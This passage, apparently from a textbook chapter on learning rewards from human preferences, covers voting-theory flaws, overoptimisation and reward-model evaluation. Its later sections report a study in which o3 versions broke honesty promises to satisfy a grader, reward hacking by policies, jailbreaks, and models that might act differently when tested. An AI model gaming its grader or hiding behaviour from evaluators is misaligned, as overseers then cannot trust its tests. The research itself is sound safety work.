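Reasons helped most with images, where colour is easy to pick up. In the second row they hardly helped, probably because the larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, which already showed that colour didn't matter. A developer who can vary the colour may not need to ask for reasons.

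Not every label needs a reason, either. In one of the two-task tests, accuracy after the colour swap was 82% with a reason for every pair and 78% with reasons for a quarter of them. A model trained on that task alone, without reasons, got 54%. But a program supplied all the labels and reasons, and the reasons were always true. People's reasons can be less reliable. As described earlier, most participants in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

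### Judging one quality at a time

People could also compare two clips on each quality separately. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to move toast to a plate. One attempt might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. People can easily say which attempt is more hygienic, even when they find it hard to say which is better overall.

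The annotators watched pairs of attempts and named the qualities they wanted to judge. For 295 pairs of toast attempts, they gave more than 1,477 judgements under 41 names. One reward model, trained on all of these judgements, takes the name of a quality as an input, so it can give the same attempt a high score for speed and a low one for hygiene. The policy then trained on five of the qualities, with a separate score for each. The robot's user sets how high each score should be.

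The researchers compared this with asking only which attempt was better overall. The table shows success rates on a real robot, with 20 attempts per method.

| Task | Overall comparisons | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plate the toast | 10% | 70% |
| Fold a pair of shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 19% | 81% |

The "overall" version had about as many labels as the version with separate qualities on every task except the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. The version with separate qualities succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best alternative, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts. Part of that gap comes from the bowl task, in which the requested bowl changes and a single overall score can't represent the request. The gap is still large without that task, at 73% to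 40%.

Because people watch the videos only once, each judgement of a single quality took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, so five judgements on a pair take about 2.7 times as long as one overall comparison. Annotators named the qualities themselves only in the toast task. In the other tasks the researchers chose the list, and any quality missing from it would have gone unjudged. Even with separate scores, someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for hygiene.

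### When a feature matters only sometimes

How much a feature matters can depend on the situation. A kitchen robot should keep away from a hot stove but can pass close to a cold one. Suppose passing close lowers the reward by 4 points when the stove is hot and has no effect when it's cold, and half the comparisons come from each situation. When two clips differ only in how close the robot passes, people choose the one where it stays farther away 98% of the time if the stove is hot and 50% of the time if it's cold, or 74% overall.

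A reward model with one fixed penalty for being close fits that 74% with a penalty of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. This is lower than the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. If a detour lowers the reward by 2 points, the robot will never take it and will drive past the hot stove every time.

A reward model that takes the stove's temperature as an input could learn the right rule from enough comparisons. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu try to teach the rule with fewer comparisons in *Context Matters* (2025) by asking directly about the effect of the situation. They show a person two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that there is no difference. The learner uses the answers to rescale the feature, so that it barely changes with distance when the stove is cold and changes a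 lot when it's hot. It can then use the rescaled feature in any later task.

With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 questions asked beforehand for every method, so the saving is largest when a robot learns many tasks that share the same features.

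Twelve people taught a robot how close a utensil should come to a person or a stove. They rated the result significantly higher after 50 questions than after 25, and improvement levelled off between 50 and 100. They also differed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six had roughly the same rule, and the other six had five different rules between them.

### Do people judge the clip or the decisions in it?

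The usual method for video clips assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall regret (a different measure from the ratio used earlier to choose queries). When actions have predictable results, it is

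$$\text{regret} \;=\; V(\text{start}) \;-\; \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where V is the highest total reward that the machine could still collect from that point.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is ten steps away. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual assumption that people compare total rewards predicts a 50–50 split. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible total from its starting point, assuming the van takes the shortest route after the clip ends. It is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. If people choose by regret, 98% prefer the first clip.

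To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game, with rewards described as dollars gained or lost. Fifty people who understood the rules gave 1,812 answers. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for predictions based on total reward and 0.57 for those based on regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This is roughly like giving each person's actual answer a 54% chance using total reward and 57% using regret, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

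The regret assumption's better fit helped most when labels were scarce. With 18 to 90 labels, it led to nearly optimal driving more often than the total-reward assumption did. With about 180 labels or more, both assumptions always led to nearly optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the labels purely to help the total-reward method. Without those labels, that method drove worse than a van moving at random.

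Regret, too, is an imperfect model of human preferences, because it relies on people recognising a good action when they see one, which a beginner watching a chess game often can't do. People may also judge a gamble by how it turned out, and total reward describes such judgments better.

### What the wrong assumption does to the reward

In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), the researchers worked out what the usual software learns if people really do choose by regret. It doesn't learn the reward for each step but how much worse the step is than the best one available, a quantity called the advantage. For the van:

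| Step | True reward | Learned score | Learned score plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Away from it | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish them. The constant was harmless for answers to the same prompt, but here it can lead to a bad policy because the van controls how long the task lasts. The van drives straight to its destination with the scores in the middle column, but with those in the last column it gains 1 point every time it moves a step away and back, so it never arrives.

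The same thing can happen if people do judge total reward, since adding 2 points to a true reward of −1 also makes driving for ever worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making every run the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest letting clips continue after the van arrives, with zero reward for each further step. This ties the scores to a known zero. In simulations, it moved them closer to the right level, though not all the way.

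Treating the learned scores as rewards does little harm if the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. The policy that maximises the scores is then also the best one for the true reward, and it is easier to learn because each score immediately shows whether a step was right. Treating the scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. The researchers think this may explain why the usual method works so well despite describing people poorly.

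The learned scores are less useful if the environment changes. If a road closes and the van has to take a detour, the true reward of −1 per step still favours the shortest open route, but the learned scores penalise every detour step that was a bad choice before the closure.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach, changing how people answer rather than adjusting the model. It proposes training and question formats that steer people towards whichever rule the software is built on.

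### One reward for people who disagree

So far the comparisons could all have come from one person. Suppose instead that 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. If nobody makes mistakes, A beats both B and C with 55% of the votes, and B beats C with 100%.

If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. It ranks B first and predicts that only 37% of people prefer A to B, when 55% do. If the developer drops C, which nobody ranks first, and fits the model again, the order reverses and A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

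This follows from how the fit works. When the loss is as low as possible, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually got:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is the share of people who prefer answer i to answer j. The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the fit ranks answers by their total share of wins. A has 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B has 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and C has 0.45. This total is called the Borda count in voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that reward learning always ranks answers by Borda count when every pair is equally common and the reward model can assign any rewards.

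B is a defensible winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of people rank A last. But nobody chose this voting rule, and the outcome depends on how often each pair happens to appear in the data. If people compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs, A would come first. This could easily happen if pairs were selected because people are closely divided on them, since people are closely divided between A and B but not between B and C.

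The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.90, C's rises to 1.00, and A wins with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the reward model's inputs. One example is who is answering, and the stove's temperature would be another if the robot couldn't sense it. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. As with the two chatbots discussed earlier,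 counting choices doesn't measure how much each group gains or loses.

Hidden context can arise even when annotators would agree with each other. Anthropic asked people to choose the more helpful answer for one part of HH-RLHF and the less harmful answer for another. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input doesn't include which instruction applied to each pair.

### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

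*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. The first is that if the majority votes on all the pairs fit a single ranking, the reward should follow that ranking. Reward learning fails this requirement in the 55–45 example, where the majority votes give the ranking A, B, C but the reward gives B, A, C.

The second, called Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get a higher reward. This always holds if the reward model can give each answer any reward and every pair is equally common. But Ge and colleagues proved that it can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof covers a broad class of loss functions, so replacing the cross-entropy loss with another convex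 one doesn't generally help.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a small example that works even for one person. Suppose clips of a robot differ in speed and care, and the person gives care twice as much weight as speed. Clip a is one unit faster than clip b and equally careful. Clip c is 0.01 units slower than b but 0.01 units more careful, so the person slightly prefers c to b.

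Now suppose the total size of the learner's weights is limited, so more weight on speed leaves less for care. Two of the three comparisons involve clip a, whose advantage is almost entirely speed, so putting nearly all the weight on speed lowers the loss considerably. The comparison between b and c barely affects the loss because the clips are almost identical. The learner therefore ranks b above c, contrary to the only judgment it was given on that pair. Disagreements among several people can limit the weights in the same way, because large weights produce confident predictions and someone's answer always contradicts them.

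Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to AI feedback, where the "voters" can be written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could get the higher reward. They prove that this can happen even with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with bounded weights and any fixed width of at least two.

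Under certain assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimous preferences if the data are changed so that the differences between compared answers all have the same size and point equally often in every direction. Real datasets don't look like this, and the first requirement can fail even with data that do. All these results show that reversals are possible, but they don't show how common reversals are. In the example, the person hardly cares whether b or c wins.

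### Preferences that go round in a circle

Sometimes no single ranking agrees with every majority preference. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split between any two.

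No other rewards would fit either, because the log-odds would have to equal differences in rewards, which cancel around a circle:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A) \;=\; 0$$

In the example, each of the three log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69, so they add up to 2.08. The votes can break this rule even when the majorities fit a clear ranking, as in the earlier example of uneven attention, where the sum is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5.

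Xing looked for circular preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 language models. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that rewards can explain and a circular part that they can't. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds with more weight on pairs that had more votes.

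Chance produces some circularity, because each pair has a limited number of votes. Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a Bradley–Terry model, and the circular part averaged 2.5%. It was as large as in the real votes in only about 0.8% of the simulations, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the circularity.

However, the loss from using one reward per model is small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for chance. The votes also come from many people asking about many things, and pooling them can create cycles even if each person's ranking is consistent, as in the example with three groups. The excess over chance was largest for coding prompts, which may be harder to judge, but the data can't show whether uneven attention caused it. Because each reward describes a whole model, the test doesn't show how often preferences between individual answers form cycles.

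### Keeping more than one number

A developer who knows which group each person belongs to could simply train two reward models in the 55–45 example, and each would fit its group perfectly. Usually the groups are unknown. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, find them from the labels. Each user marks a few short clips as good or bad, and the method then repeats two steps:

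1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward model, mostly on its own members' labels. Other users' labels count a little, so that a small group doesn't overfit.

Suppose two groups of users each have their own reward model, and each of a user's labels has an 80% chance under the first group's model and a 60% chance under the second's. If the user is equally likely to belong to either group at the start, three labels raise the probability of the first group to 70%, and ten raise it to 95%. To tell which group a user belongs to, the developer therefore needs several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. If each label were a comparison of long chatbot answers that took seven minutes, ten would take over an hour.

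In simulations with four kinds of walking and running robots, this method served users better than one policy for everyone. It also did better than training a separate policy for each user, because each user gave too few labels and some of the labels were wrong. Having only a few policies is useful for devices such as medical exoskeletons, which manufacturers have to validate before anyone uses them. But the developer chooses the number of groups, and someone whose preferences fit none of them still gets a compromise.

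Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep one reward model but have it predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In the 55–45 example, A would get a wide range because some people rank it first and others last. B's range would be narrower, so a cautious developer could choose B. The model trains on ordinary comparisons, without any record of who gave them. However, estimating a spread well generally takes more data than estimating an average.

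"Distributional Preference Learning" tested a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, set these two aims against each other. An answer that complies with such a prompt may score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so the model predicts a wide range for it. Penalising wide ranges made the reward model prefer these answers much less often. The range can reveal a disagreement, but it doesn't show which users want which answer.

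A general preference model predicts the result of each comparison directly, without rewards, so it can represent circular preferences. But it has more to learn. For 100 answers, a Bradley–Terry model needs 99 reward differences, while a fully general model needs a separate probability for each of the 4,950 pairs. A neural network can learn from far fewer labels than that suggests, because training on one pair helps it predict similar ones.

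The policy then needs another goal. Nash learning, for example, trains it to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival. When three equal groups have preferences that form a circle, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. In the 55–45 example, it always gives A, the answer that 45% of people like least.

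## How do missed preferences show up after training?

Developers usually test a reward model before they train a policy on it. They hold back some of the labelled pairs and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. A reward model can do very well on this test and still produce a bad policy.

One reason is that the test labels come from the same people as the training labels. In the earlier example, 95% of people chose a pleasant but false answer over a correction. A reward model that also prefers the false answer will match 95% of the test labels, while one that prefers the correction will match 5%.

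The other reason is that training changes what the policy does. Liu and colleagues point out that good predictions on the original answers do not guarantee good predictions on the answers the policy moves to. Suppose every answer in the labelled pairs has fewer than 300 words, and the longer one is usually better. The rule "longer is better" predicts the held-back labels well, but a policy trained on it may write 3,000 words, a length that nobody has judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

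### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of three drawers. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the arm sometimes pulled that one instead. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight video frames and the written instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded.

Before training, the arm opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. The other 68.7% were mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer looked accurate, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Wrong-drawer failures were 17% of all failures, so the overall figure hides the problem:

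$$0.17 \times 0.54 \;+\; 0.83 \times 0.91 \;\approx\; 0.85$$

The 0.91 is how often Robometer must have ranked successes above the other failures. The table shows, in percentage points, how the arm's behaviour changed with training.

| Source of the reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

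A developer who checked Robometer's accuracy and the arm's success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy, introduced at the beginning, helps explain what happened. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the average scores are 0.6 for a success, 0.55 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for other failures, and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 28%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 21%, and other failures fall from 69% to 51%. A behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces, even when something else scores higher still.

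Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would be risky in a second task, where the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Training on Robometer's scores then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise them in the other two. The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

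Redrawing each video with the other objects back in their starting positions removed the problem, because pulling the wrong drawer then earned no reward. This fix needed no new labels, but it required knowing what kind of failure to look for. The experiments concern errors in learned rewards generally, so they can't show how often human labels cause errors like this.

### Training past the peak

Overoptimisation happens when training on a learned reward goes so far that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 without paying for human labels. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

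One way to use a reward model is to have the policy write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of the chosen answer followed the curve

$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the errors catch up (it is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.1, it peaks at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10.

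Reaching d = 5 this way would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. The largest run used 60,000, which gives d = 3.2. But β was larger for smaller reward models, which puts the peak at a smaller d. The table compares two made-up values of β, with α = 1.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Quality, β = 0.1 | Quality, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
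| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

With the worse reward model, a developer who generates 60,000 answers instead of 150 pays 400 times as much for a worse result.

Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Neither did penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

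These curves don't show the effect of preferences that people's labels miss, because the gold judge's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and what people really want as a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiments don't capture. Suppose quality at distance d is d(1 − 0.1d) according to the labels, but labellers overlook a harm that grows by 0.4 for each unit of distance. True quality is then d(0.6 − 0.1d), which peaks at 0.9 when d = 3. A developer who stops at d = 5, where quality according to the labels is highest, gets a true quality of 0.5.

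### How much do more labels or better judges help?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold judge of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality that each reward model could reach grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

√(ln M) grows very slowly with M, the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.53 to 3.55, and another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well. By that formula, the next gain would take 150 million comparisons, which would still cost $300 million at $2 each. The theory also implies that the safe distance from the starting policy, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows only with the logarithm of M, so a developer with ten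 times as many labels can't safely train ten times as far. The experiments tested only ways of choosing among or reweighting finished answers, leaving human labels and policy training to future work.

A more accurate judge may not help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, either after reasoning or immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often on held-out pairs with the gold judge, a larger model trained on Reddit votes. But policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. With one reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point, a policy whose judge had received no special training was at 542.

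The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Nobody has shown that the original judge recognises good writing in stories unlike those on Reddit.

### Accuracy doesn't make a good teacher

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose a policy's three most likely answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while very bad answers, which it never writes, score 0. The ranking is correct, but the policy gains almost no reward by switching to the best answer.

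Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives likely answers similar scores. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the scores' variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

One set of experiments compared reward models on the same scale, using another reward model as the ground truth. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 improved the policy more slowly than models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Accuracy becomes more important the longer training lasts, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward stops improving sooner and may then get worse. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

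*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) can help a developer rule out poor reward models, but not choose the best of the good ones. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy, including some of the top scorers, often did much worse. Benchmark scores are even less predictive for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks and found rank correlations with reinforcement learning results of only 0.03 to 0.37.

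In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy twice, each time with a different AI judge. The two judges' scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed.

On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices made by the judge behind the collapse had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge. In the paper's illustration, someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder reply, but because it uses bullet points. Accuracy that counted only correct choices made for sound reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The study tested only a handful of judges, and another AI model wrote or compiled the reference reasons, so the same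 test with human experts could turn out differently.

### Training a fresh policy on the old reward

When a policy learns alongside its reward model and starts to exploit an error, people see the resulting behavior in the next queries and vote against it, which corrects the reward model. The finished reward model may still have other errors that this policy never encountered.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for such errors by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how much the original policy practised between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The original policy performed better with more practice, but new policies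 trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

They think the cause was a lack of variety in the labels. A policy that trains a lot soon runs well, so nearly all the queries compare good runs. The reward model then learns little about how a robot gets from flailing to running, which is what a new policy has to learn. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a related gap for language models: if developers build each pair from the best of many answers, few pairs compare answers of middling quality.

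Ensembles helped in a smaller test, where the policy had to stay in one of two rooms. With a single reward model, fresh policies did much worse than the original almost as often as they did much better. When the rewards from five models were averaged, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The single models sometimes gave high rewards to places in the other room that the original policy had rarely visited, and averaging reduced these errors. Both tasks were simple and a program supplied the labels, so ensembles may help less with a chatbot.

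### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

A policy can also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. This looks the same as aiming for what the user wants as long as the grader and the user want the same thing. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others on documents saying the reverse.

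The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

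This is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from people, because the grader in the documents was an automatic one for code and the tests were coding tasks. A reward model is also a grader, so a policy could learn to aim for its scores in the same way, but these experiments don't measure whether that happens. If it does, good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

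### Checking the trained policy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test the final system with new human judgements, safety tests and prompts designed to make it fail, because a high reward isn't enough. The experiments above suggest four checks.

The simplest check is to have people compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. 400 comparisons cost $800 at $2 each and give a margin of error of about five percentage points. This would probably catch 3,000-word answers and needless apologies. Even with new people, it would miss anything that the original labellers also missed. As described earlier, training can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making more of them correct. A few hundred comparisons will also miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one answer in 1,000,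 people must examine about 3,000 answers, and they still have to recognise the failure when they see it.

Developers can also measure qualities that nobody asked the labellers about. For the coffee robot, these might include noise, scratched furniture and collisions with the dog. They need to measure each one separately before and after training, because an overall success rate can rise along with the failures, as it did with the drawers. Before training, they can also sort the starting policy's failures by type and look for any type that scores well above the average. But developers can't measure failures they haven't thought of, and the check before training will also miss failures that the starting policy never produces.

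Training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward can expose errors in situations the original policy never reached. This check matters most when the developer plans to reuse the reward for a new model. People or an independent test must judge the result, because the learned reward will give high scores to any behaviour that exploits it. If the labels favoured flattery, both policies will probably flatter, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. The check also requires another training run, which cost about $25 for an Atari game in 2017 but could be enormously expensive for a leading language model.

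Careful expert review comes closest to measuring what people would want on reflection. The developer gives experts enough time, sources to consult and the chance to run code, then compares their choices with ordinary labels on the same pairs. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, 200 reviews cost $10,000. If the experts' choices consistently differ from the labels in one direction, for example on confident answers with subtle errors, the developer has found a preference that the labels missed. Experts may still share the labellers' blind spots, disagree about values, or overlook harm that takes weeks to appear.

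A model that detects when it is being tested could pass all four checks and behave differently in ordinary use. Developers can look for this by reviewing a sample of real conversations after release, but by then users have already encountered the failure.
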